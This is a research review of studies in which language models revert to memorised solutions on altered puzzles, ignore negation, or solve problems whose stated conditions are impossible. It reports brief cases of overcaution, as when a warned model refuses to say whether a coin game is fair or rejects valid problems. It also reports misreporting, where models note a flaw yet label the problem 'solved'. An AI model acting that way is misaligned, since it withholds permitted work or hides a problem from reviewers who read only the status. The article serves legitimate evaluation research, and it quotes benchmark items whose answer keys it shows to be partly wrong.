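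Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained material from the original puzzle, and the proportion was similar for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is much better evidence of archetype override than a fall in accuracy would be. If the near-copies count as reversions, o1 reverted on 23 per cent of all 97 pairs.

However, that rate applies to puzzles that the researchers selected because they cause reversion. The puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still reused the old solution or gave the old answer, and to try another edit if not. The rate for an ordinary edit to a famous puzzle could be much lower. The selection may also make newer models look better than they are, if the writers checked their edits mainly against older ones.

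Some models gave the familiar solution to a different puzzle. In one altered puzzle, a drawer contains ten pairs of green socks, all identical, and the question is how many socks must be drawn to guarantee a matching pair. The answer is 2. In the original, the socks come in three colours and the answer is 4. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 11, reasoning that the first ten socks could come from ten different pairs, which would make sense if every pair were different.

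### The same logic in a new setting

The models might have failed the altered puzzles because they couldn't do the reasoning, even though it looks easy. To check this, Malek and colleagues reworded the 64 altered puzzles whose answers are numbers or categories. In one, they replaced the chameleons with football fans. The scores below cover only those 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Altered and reworded (%) |
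|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |

All nine models did better after rewording, by 5 to 19 points. A gain of 5 points is only about three puzzles, so o3's improvement could be chance, but it would be surprising if all nine gains were. The models still failed between 20 and 52 per cent of the reworded puzzles, which are supposed to be obvious.

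When a model solves the football version, which is the control, but fails the chameleon version, the failure can't be because the logic of that pair is too hard for the model. The stored answer is also unlikely to be wrong, because both versions share it.

Three explanations remain:

- The cause was archetype override.
- The model recognised the puzzle, saw 15 chameleons where it expected 13, and took the 15 for a slip. Rewording would help here too, since nobody would take the football fans for a misprint of the chameleons.
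- The altered text was less clear. Its writers had to keep as much of the original wording as they could, while the rewording could start afresh.

The way the researchers selected puzzles makes the third explanation harder to dismiss. They kept an altered puzzle if models failed it, but kept a rewording only if the model that wrote it could solve it. A confusing altered puzzle could pass the first check and a clearer rewording could pass the second, which would produce a gap without any memorisation. A fairer control would select both by the same rule.

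The paper gives only total scores, which show the minimum number of puzzles that a model failed in altered form but solved after rewording, not the exact number. GPT-4o failed 67 per cent of the altered puzzles, and rewording corrected at least 19 percentage points of that. o1 failed 50 per cent, and rewording corrected at least 9 points. This seems low, given that four-fifths of o1's wrong answers contained old material. o1 might have failed some of those puzzles however they were worded, or it might have matched the version about football fans to the chameleon puzzle and applied the old argument again.

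*Beyond Memorization* (2026) tests models on puzzles about what people know of each other's knowledge, using three famous stories and four new ones, after checking that the new stories did not seem to appear in existing puzzles of this kind. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) estimates how well nine models have memorised each riddle. Stronger memorisation went with higher accuracy on the original riddle and lower accuracy on its altered look-alike. This pattern is hard to explain by unclear wording, but it fits both archetype override and mistaken correction, since a model can only "correct" a puzzle to a version it has learned.

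### What the Phantom Recall errors show

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of their 25 puzzles. Of the six closed models, o3 solved 89 variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 87, Claude Sonnet 4 81, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 69 and GPT-4o 44. Five small open models solved between 33 (Mistral 7B) and 74 (Qwen2.5 7B). Three people marked the closed models' answers, but an automatic judge scored the open models, so it isn't certain that Qwen2.5 7B beat Gemini 2.5 Flash.

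The paper describes the leading models as nearly perfect on the original puzzles and worse than people on the variants. It gives no scores for either claim, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Its printed examples are more informative. In a familiar riddle, a condemned man has to choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed assassins and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions' room is safe because the lions must have starved. The variant changes three years to three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still chose the lions, and all justified the choice with the false claim that lions would be dead or harmless after three days without food.

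The variant is a flawed test, though, because a model could reject the lions and still be marked wrong. The stored answer is the first room, which the text describes as "full of fireplace of raging fires", apparently because a fire in a fireplace is harmless.

Another variant suggests that a model can notice changed wording and still interpret it as the original. In the original puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random. The chance of a collision is 3/4, because the ants avoid each other only if all three go the same way. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the answer is 0. All three models answered 3/4. One wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", much as a model in the tests by Jang and colleagues treated "not the Tower of Hanoi" as a typing error. The ant phrase does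 read like a mistake, because an ant that must go clockwise has no random choice to make.

The researchers also classified errors step by step, taking ten responses from each of the five open models and dividing every sentence into a premise and a conclusion. For example, a step with a sound premise and a wrong conclusion is a deductive failure, and a step with both wrong is a compounded failure. These two kinds made up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of steps. Between 46 and 51 per cent were sound, and most of the rest only restated something. Among faulty premises, the most common type was insufficient evidence (24 to 27 per cent), followed by unsupported assumptions (21 to 23 per cent).

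No category covers steps taken from the original puzzle. The claim about starving lions could count as an unsupported assumption, but so could an invented detail unrelated to the old riddle. The paper concludes that recalled solutions and needlessly elaborate reasoning dominate the errors, but the classification doesn't measure recalled solutions. It also covers only the small open models. GPT-4o did the classification on a larger scale and agreed with the human annotators 71 per cent of the time, so differences of a few points between categories mean little.

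### Warnings, examples and rewritten prompts

Yan and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt. The first is a warning that the problem contains no mistakes and should be taken literally, with no mention that a condition has changed. The others are worked examples, either the original puzzle with its solution or other altered puzzles with theirs. The table shows scores on the altered text problems and average gains in percentage points.

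| Added to the prompt | o1 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Gain, nine leading models | Gain, all 25 set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 22.7 | – | – |
| Warning | 41.0 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Original puzzle and solution | 38.2 | 28.4 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Original puzzle and solution, with warning | 49.4 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 7.8 |
| One other altered puzzle | 34.4 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Five other altered puzzles | 43.9 | 27.8 | 10.3 | 6.0 |

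Every addition helped on average, but even with the best one, o1 scored 37 points lower than on the originals. Weaker models gained less. The averages for the examples across all set-ups are slightly uncertain because the paper prints the same four scores for DeepSeek-V3 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long chain of thought, which looks like a copying error.

The warning also lowered scores on the original problems by about 3 points on average, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 81.9 to 44.4 per cent. When asked whether a coin game was fair, the model refused to answer because the problem didn't define "fair".

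For the unsolvable problems, combining the warning with an example of another unsolvable problem worked best. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13.1 to 58.1 per cent, o1's from 13.8 to 41.3 and DeepSeek-R1's from 3.1 to 11.3. Such an example may also lead a model to call solvable problems unsolvable, but the paper gives no scores that would show whether this happened.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote the whole prompt. They told the models to read the problem twice, list the given information, solve the problem step by step and check the answer. They also told them not to use memorised solutions, unstated assumptions or "standard" interpretations that the text doesn't support. With the new prompt, the number of variants solved, out of 149, rose from 46 to 53 for Llama, 33 to 41 for Mistral, 48 to 57 for Phi, 74 to 84 for Qwen and 40 to 55 for InternLM, gains of 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The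 researchers refined the prompt by testing it on benchmark problems. If those included any of the 149 variants, the gains on new puzzles would probably be smaller.

### Why a warning might help

If a warning improves a model's answers, the model may have noticed the change but taken it for a mistake until the warning ruled that out, or it may have overlooked the change and read more closely once warned. Giving the model five other altered puzzles as examples doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because the examples could teach it that odd conditions are intentional or that it should read carefully.

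Even with the warning, o1 failed 59 per cent of the altered problems, so Yan and colleagues conclude that mistaken corrections can't be the whole explanation. This is reasonable, although a model might still correct a problem despite the warning, because users can be wrong about whether their own text contains mistakes.

A better experiment would compare two warnings, one stating only that the text contains no errors and the other asking only for careful reading. If the first helped much more, that would suggest that models mistake the change for an error and correct it. The researchers could also ask each model to list the differences between the problem and the famous version. A model that solves the famous version but then names the change can detect it, though it may not have noticed it while solving. To find out whether it did, the researchers would need to look for the change in its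 chain of thought, as with the ants.

### Newer models and leaked puzzles

The scores on RoR-Bench, Unpuzzles and Phantom Recall all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and a search found no re-run on a model from 2026. The closest is a personal project, *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (May 2026), which gave 94 short prompts, including modified riddles, to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.5) and two Anthropic ones (Opus 4.7 and 4.8). According to the report, the models still differ on only a handful of the prompts. But the set also tests other things, such as social cues and physical common sense, so it can't replace a re-run.

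Results from a re-run would now be hard to interpret because the puzzles may have leaked into training data. RoR-Bench and Unpuzzles are both public, and Malek and colleagues hope that developers will use theirs to improve models. Altered puzzles also circulated before these papers, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention that users often share screenshots of models failing simple logic questions. A model trained on both versions of the locker puzzle could give both answers, 10 and 50, from memory.

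A new alteration can help show whether a model is repeating a familiar answer. Suppose three people walk past the 100 lockers, instead of the two in the published alteration. After the first two, the 50 odd-numbered lockers are open. The third person closes the 17 odd-numbered lockers that are multiples of three and opens the 16 even-numbered ones, leaving 49 open. An answer of 10 probably comes from the famous puzzle, and an answer of 50 may come from the published alteration.

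Researchers could also date altered puzzles and test each model only on those written after its training data ends. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles from a public forum, sets aside 254 that people posted after the training data of six of its nine models ends. Its puzzles are unaltered, though, so its scores can't show whether models revert to the familiar answer.

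## Reasoning models that read the change and then discard it

When a model gives the original answer to an altered puzzle, its score doesn't show whether it missed the change or noticed it and solved the original anyway. The two failures probably need different fixes, because telling a model to read more carefully won't help much if it has already read the changed condition and rejected it.

A written chain of thought can help show whether a model missed a change or noticed it and then discarded it. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The options include "go to jail" and "find god". The model wrote that jail is the main legal consequence of murder, so murder causes people to go to jail and doesn't prevent it. It then dismissed "guilty conscience"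 and chose "go to jail". The answer key's choice, "find god", is debatable, but the model's reasoning clearly took the word "prevent" into account, and its answer contradicted that reasoning. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a test with interactive visual puzzles, a model worked out where a falling block would land, then submitted the cell it had picked at the start.

However, the written chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may leave out a condition it used or include one it ignored. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests for unused steps by deleting them. Claude Opus answered one medical question in two steps, and removing either step left the answer unchanged. This doesn't prove that the steps were unused, because the model may have filled in the missing one. Still, it makes a correct restatement of a condition only moderate evidence that the model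 worked from that restatement.

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question can show what the model is able to notice, without relying on its chain of thought. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem mentions 14 items but no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it could not determine the total in dollars. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model answered 42 without comment. The model could evidently notice the missing price, although using a price given in the question is reasonable.

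### ReasoningTrap

In May 2025, Jang and colleagues published ReasoningTrap, a benchmark built to catch models that understand a condition and then ignore it, which they call reasoning rigidity. It has 164 altered problems: 34 from AIME, 50 from the hardest level of MATH-500, and 80 puzzles based on ten classic ideas. GPT-4o mini proposed five altered versions of each competition problem. Another model, o4-mini, solved them and checked that they were consistent, solvable and different from the original, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed those that passed. Only 50 of the 650 altered versions of MATH-500 problems remained.

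The altered puzzles are meant to be trivial. In one, 12 coins are described as identical, despite a rumour that one is heavier. In another, the task is to measure 3 gallons with a set of jugs that includes a 3-gallon jug.

The checks let some errors through. Three of the six mathematics problems printed as samples are faulty:

- One asks for all solutions of (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2. The stored answer is 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3.
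- Another uses each number from 1 to 9 once, with six consecutive numbers on top of a fraction, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / ghi. The stored answer is 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) / (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84.
- The third asks for the least value of a + b, where b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

The researchers marked mathematics answers by exact matching, so a careful model that answered only 3 to the first problem would fail, while one that multiplied out the fraction and forgot to check the denominator would pass. Marking errors like this could make models that reason at length look worse than they are.

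### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

To separate misunderstanding from rigidity, Jang and colleagues added a comprehension check. GPT-4o mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether any part resembled the correct solution to the altered problem. The researchers then calculated accuracy among only the responses that passed:

accuracy after comprehension = correct responses that passed the check / all responses that passed the check

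We can also use their figures to calculate how often a model passed the check but still got the problem wrong, by multiplying the share of responses that passed by (1 − accuracy after comprehension). The table gives the results for the puzzles. Each row compares an ordinary model with a reasoning model built on it, or one model with its long chain of thought switched off and on.

| Model | Correct, ordinary (%) | Correct, reasoning (%) | Passed the check but wrong, ordinary (%) | Passed the check but wrong, reasoning (%) |
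|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68 | 37 | 22 | 59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65 | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54 | 51 | 27 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 66 | 28 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 53 | 18 | 27 |

Long reasoning hurt the two Qwen3 models badly, even though 96 to 97 per cent of their reasoning responses passed the check. It made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the check less often when it reasoned at length (80 per cent of responses, down from 89), so only part of its loss looks like rigidity. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, was an exception, solving 38 per cent of the puzzles compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary version.

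The altered AIME problems were much harder for reasoning models than the originals. With its long chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved 73 per cent of the original problems and 30 per cent of the altered ones. On the altered problems, Qwen3-235B scored 43 per cent without long reasoning and 21 per cent with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 51 to 47 per cent.

The comprehension check is rough because it measures resemblance to the new solution, not recognition of the altered condition. A response could pass just because it includes an opening step that both versions share. It could also fail because the judge had little to read. Only 40 per cent of o4-mini's puzzle responses passed, possibly because OpenAI doesn't reveal that model's full chain of thought.

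### Where the chain departs

In the classic rabbit problem, a newborn pair takes time to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...). In ReasoningTrap's version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of pairs stays at one.

According to Jang and colleagues' description of the chain of thought, the reasoning model identified the literal meaning but dismissed it as "trivial". It then departed from the text by assuming that the rabbits were temporarily infertile, like the young rabbits in the original problem, and applied the usual Fibonacci growth. An ordinary model accepted the condition and kept the population constant.

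The researchers identify three patterns in such chains:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model considers several readings of a plain statement and drifts between them, sometimes contradicting itself.
- **Input distrust:** the model puts an unusual condition down to a typing or translation error, as it did with the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

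They don't report how often each pattern occurs, and the first two overlap. For example, a model that concludes "permanently" must mean "temporarily" is both reinterpreting the text and doubting it.

The researchers also used a text-comparison model to check whether each paragraph of a chain was closer to the original solution or to the new one. When the reasoning models answered wrongly, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the chain went on. Accuracy was largely unaffected until that share reached about 40 per cent, then fell sharply. Models can therefore consider the familiar solution for a while and still return to the altered task.

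### Shorter reasoning and hints

If reasoning drifts as it gets longer, stopping it early might help. The researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. Its score on the altered AIME problems, which are simplified, rose from 30 to 51 per cent, but its score on the originals fell from 73 to 29 per cent because the limit was far too tight for them.

Longer reasoning isn't always harmful. On the altered MATH-500 problems, o4-mini scored 26.5 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 38.5 per cent at its highest. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that making models go back over their steps improved performance on arithmetic under changed rules by up to 60 per cent. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models and found that step-by-step reasoning generally made them worse at following instructions. It sometimes led them to neglect simple constraints,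 but it helped with some formatting requirements. The effect seems to depend on what the model does with the extra steps.

Jang and colleagues also tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. The best hint raised its score from 30 to 43 per cent on the altered AIME problems and from 31 to 41 per cent on the altered MATH-500 problems, without lowering its scores on the originals. As with the warnings in the puzzle tests, the model still failed more than half the time, although faulty stored answers could explain some of those failures.

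### Impossible engineering problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 mostly newer models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a flawed version that the model should reject, because one changed value or assumption makes the situation impossible. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt gave no warning that a problem might be flawed.

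The researchers took much more care with the stored answers than ReasoningTrap did. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million. For three of the five problem types, a separate engineering program also confirmed that each planted flaw made the situation impossible.

In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, and a gauge there confirms this in the valid version. In the flawed version, the gauge shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 mm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra noticed the contradiction and rejected the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the other data, calculated the answer without it, and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading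 in its calculation without checking it.

The table shows the results for all seven Claude models. The last column gives the number of flawed problems that each model reported as solved despite stating the flaw in its reply.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 30) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | Flaw stated but reported as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
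| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Between them, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 flawed problems. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies and answered a corrected version of the problem in 11. An engineer reading the whole reply would see the correction, but a program that read only the status would miss it.

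The older models' failures were more varied. Sonnet 5 often made a calculation that should have exposed the flaw and then drew the wrong conclusion (14 problems). Haiku 4.5 usually neither checked nor mentioned the flaw (21 problems). Opus 4.8 failed in both ways. It stated the flaw in eight replies, but in five of them it still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

Eight of the 12 misses by the three newer models involved the gauge, so they may reflect difficulty with that type of problem more than with flawed problems in general. On 20 pairs of simpler problems, the same three models failed to reject the flawed version 23 times in total and stated the flaw in only 11 of those replies. AI models, not engineers, judged whether a reply stated the flaw. These judges saw only the replies, so a tested model could have noticed a flaw while reasoning and not mentioned it.

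In those eight gauge cases, the models gave exactly the answers to the valid problem, so the cases count as reversions. But the models can't have memorized those answers, because Yang and Wang had generated new numbers for the test. The models relied on the beam calculation rather than the gauge, as an engineer who suspected the instrument might.

None of the Claude models rejected a valid problem in this first test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 of the 30 valid problems and only 10 of the flawed ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. If the test had included only flawed problems, those 10 rejections would have looked like successful detection.

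### Giving models a way to report the flaw

About a day later, Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with two answer formats. One offered "cannot solve" as before, while the other replaced it with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Neither prompt told the models to check the problem. Sonnet 5 reached a usage limit, so its results cover only 16 pairs. In each cell below, the first number is for "cannot solve" and the second is for "flawed".

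| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Valid problems rejected | Both versions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

The new format greatly increased rejections for three of the models, but three also solved fewer valid problems. The change had no overall benefit for Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most flawed problems.

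One reason may be that "cannot solve" is ambiguous. A model that has corrected a problem and calculated an answer may treat it as solved, while "flawed" fits what it has already written. The new format probably also led models to check for flaws, because Opus 4.8 had not stated the flaw in most of its earlier failures, and listing defect types signals that there may be one to find.

Opus 5's results also varied widely from run to run. With the original format, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in the retest, although the prompt hadn't changed. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its answers vary a lot. Comparing the two formats is more reliable than comparing results with the earlier runs, because Yang and Wang tested both formats over the same periods.

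An earlier test on nine pairs combined the "flawed" option with a warning to check for missing, contradictory or impossible information. The number of flawed problems rejected rose from 3 to 9 for Opus 5, from 1 to 9 for Opus 4.8, from 0 to 8 for Sonnet 5, from 7 to 9 for both Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, and only from 1 to 4 for Haiku 4.5. Opus 5.5 had already rejected all nine. Haiku 4.5 also rejected three valid problems, and Opus 4.8 rejected one valid problem.

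In later runs with five of these models, the warning alone and the new format alone each led to 43 rejections out of 45, compared with 18 in the earlier runs with neither. Either change may therefore be enough, but the runs took place at different times, so the comparison can't isolate their effects.

### Familiar solution, suspected slip or pressure to answer

Repeating a familiar solution plausibly explains the result on the rabbit problem, because the model replaced the altered condition with the one from the famous problem. It explains less of the result on the engineering test, where the models may have used familiar methods but stated the contradiction and had no remembered answer to repeat.

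Training may also reward models for always giving an answer. Consistent with this, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models can recognise flaws in unanswerable questions and still fail to decline them. But pressure to answer can't by itself explain the rabbit example, because "one pair" is also an answer, and a correct one. Training on difficult problems might still teach a model to distrust answers that seem too easy.

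The models may discard the change because they take it for a mistake by the user. This would explain why the model replaced "permanently" with "temporarily" in one case and set aside the gauge reading in the other. It would also explain the reversed mathematics problem, in which a model rejected a negative number of feet and argued its way back to the original answer. But the hints about typing errors helped only partly, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

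Neither study separates the three explanations, and Yang and Wang say theirs wasn't designed to test the one based on training. Two further experiments could separate them.

The first test would make two changes to the rabbit problem, separately and together. One replaces the rabbits with something unfamiliar, such as machines that can never copy themselves. The other adds a note that the condition is intentional. If the model is repeating the familiar solution, the new setting should help much more than the note. If the model treats the condition as a mistake, the note should help with the rabbits but make little difference with the machines, because that problem has no famous version to restore.

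The second experiment would train two copies of one model on the same mixture of valid and flawed problems. One copy would earn rewards only for correct numerical answers, and the other also for rejecting flawed problems. If the first copy more often stated a flaw and still reported "solved" on new kinds of problem, the reward would be the likely cause. The closest existing evidence is mixed. Jang and colleagues found that five versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning all did worse on the altered AIME problems than the ordinary model. But two reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-32B scored 52 and 49 per cent, against 46 for the ordinary model. These versions also differed in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

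## Questions with "not" added, and what happens inside the model

Adding "not" to a short question changes it by only one word, so researchers can also compare what happens inside a model as it processes each version.

### Larger models that did worse

Early studies found that models often ignored the added "not". *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) compared ordinary prompts with negated ones in commonsense reasoning, sentence completion and question answering. Larger models tended to do worse on the negated prompts, which they treated like the ordinary ones. The researchers conjectured that large models had learned ordinary phrasing so thoroughly that they treated the "not" as a grammatical error.

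Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang submitted a similar test, NeQA, to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. NeQA uses a program to negate multiple-choice questions, which swaps the right and wrong answers. One question is what a beagle is not a type of, with the options "dog" and "pigeon". According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), small models scored about 50 per cent, as they would by guessing. Many series of models, including GPT-3, Gopher and all the Anthropic models, fell below 50 per cent once their training exceeded about 10²² arithmetic operations.

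Scores well below 50 per cent are good evidence here that a model is answering the original question, because every wrong answer is the correct answer to that question and guessing would produce it only half the time.

A simple formula shows how a model can get worse by learning more. Let q be the chance that it picks the right answer to the original question, and n the chance that it takes the "not" into account. Then:

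accuracy on negated questions = q × n + (1 − q) × (1 − n)

Suppose n is 0.2. A model that does no better than chance on the original questions (q = 0.5) scores 50 per cent on the negated ones, while a model that gets most of the originals right (q = 0.9) scores 26 per cent. If n rises to 0.8, the second model scores 74 per cent. Scores on negated questions can therefore fall as models improve on the original questions, then rise again once they learn to handle "not".

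*Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) also explains the NeQA results by splitting the task in two and combining the trends for each part. The researchers found that as they used stronger models and better prompts, the trend with model size changed from a decline in performance to a decline followed by a recovery, and then to a steady rise. Training models to follow instructions also seems to have helped. Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that only this kind of training reduced the problem, according to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*.

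### How often newer models repeat the answer

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a much larger test, with 105,048 pairs of prompts drawn from six benchmarks. Two cover facts, two cover reasoning about supplied documents or invented worlds, and two cover images. The researchers negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, one question about a photograph became "What is not the color of the clean shirt?"

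They applied three measures in sequence:

1. The share of original questions that the model answered correctly.
2. Among those, the share of answers that changed when the question was negated.
3. Among the changed answers, the share that were still of the right type, such as a city or a colour.

The reversion rate is the share of answers that stayed the same at the second step. The table shows the average rate across benchmarks, then the rates on the two sets of facts, PopQA and RippleEdits. PopQA consists of ordinary questions, while RippleEdits consists of unfinished sentences for the model to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is".

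| Model | Originals correct (%) | Reversion rate, average (%) | PopQA (%) | RippleEdits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 31.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 56.7 | 86.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 44.7 | 56.4 |
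| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 49.0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 per cent. The averages for Llama and OLMo leave out the image questions, which those models can't process, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other models' averages. Among the three Gemma models, the larger ones reverted less, which is the opposite of the early pattern on NeQA.

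When models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type in 87 to 98 per cent of cases, but it could still be wrong. For example, if a footballer later became a coach, "coach" would count as a successful change in the sentence about what his occupation is not, even though he was also a coach. The share of correctly adapted answers may therefore be somewhat lower than the share of changed ones.

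The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, though the strength of this relationship varied by model. Each model also tended to have a usual answer to negated questions of a given kind. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model reverted to the original answer more often when that was also its usual answer.

GPT-5.6 Luna marked all the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers checked its marking on a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, and their majority decision on repetition matched its decision 98 per cent of the time. This suggests the marking is probably sound, but the check covered only one model's answers.

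### Is it a fair question?

Yoon and colleagues don't state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering. If the models had to answer immediately, their reversion rates could be much lower in ordinary use, where a model may be able to reason about what the "not" means first. For the open models, the researchers studied how the answer forms at the last word of the prompt, so at least that part involved no chain of thought.

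The questions are also strange. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers, and hardly anyone would have a reason to ask it. A model that answers "Madrid" might have processed the "not" correctly but treated it as the user's mistake.

The researchers' checks don't settle this. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to reject questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, but told it to ignore whether a question sounded natural. It rejected 17 per cent of the original 126,756 pairs, mainly because "never" added an idea of time. Three of the researchers reviewed 240 questions using the same criteria. Nobody tested people on the questions, so we don't know how often they would revert.

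Odd questions are probably not the whole explanation, though. "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" is hard to read as a request for his occupation, yet all eight models reverted more often on these sentences than on PopQA's questions. The two sets cover different facts, so a direct comparison would be better. Researchers could ask models to "name a city that is not the capital of Spain", which is a normal request. A model that passes this version but answers "Madrid" to the odd one was probably confused by the wording.

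### From "not" to a different answer

Yoon and colleagues also examined how four of the open models arrive at a new answer. A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Two kinds of component do most of the updating:

- Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives the earlier tokens different weights and takes more information from those with a higher weight.
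- Neurons work on one token at a time. A neuron responds to a particular pattern in the token's numbers and adds something of its own, such as a push towards the word "Paris".

After the last layer, the model turns the numbers for the final token of the prompt into a score for every possible next token. The highest-scoring token usually begins the answer.

To find out which components matter, the researchers ran a model on both versions of a question, moved some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference shifted. They did this for questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, their main example, the process works roughly like this:

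1. In layers 8 to 11, the "not" alters the representation of the words that name the type of answer, such as "the capital of".
2. In layers 22 to 25, those words and others pass the effect on to the last token. Very little travels there directly from "not".
3. The last token now contains what the researchers call the negation signal, a change that is similar whatever the question is about.
4. Heads that normally retrieve the answer pay less attention to "Spain", so the push towards "Madrid" weakens.
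5. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
6. A small group of neurons tips the balance towards a particular city, such as Paris.

The negation signal is simply an average. The researchers took the last token's numbers for each negated prompt, subtracted the numbers for the original prompt, and averaged the differences over many pairs. They then removed the signal from new negated prompts:

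new numbers = numbers with "not" − average difference

If the signal produces the new answer, removing it should bring back the old one. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the signal restored the old answer in 48.6 per cent of cases at the layer where removal worked best.

The evidence is weaker for other models. When the researchers removed the signal at one fixed layer, the share of original answers rose from 13.8 to 40.1 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent in Qwen3.5 9B. It was almost unchanged in Llama 3.1 8B, at 19.6 per cent before and 19.7 per cent after. The fixed layer was a poor choice for Llama, because removing the signal affected that model's preferences most at a much earlier layer, layer 13.

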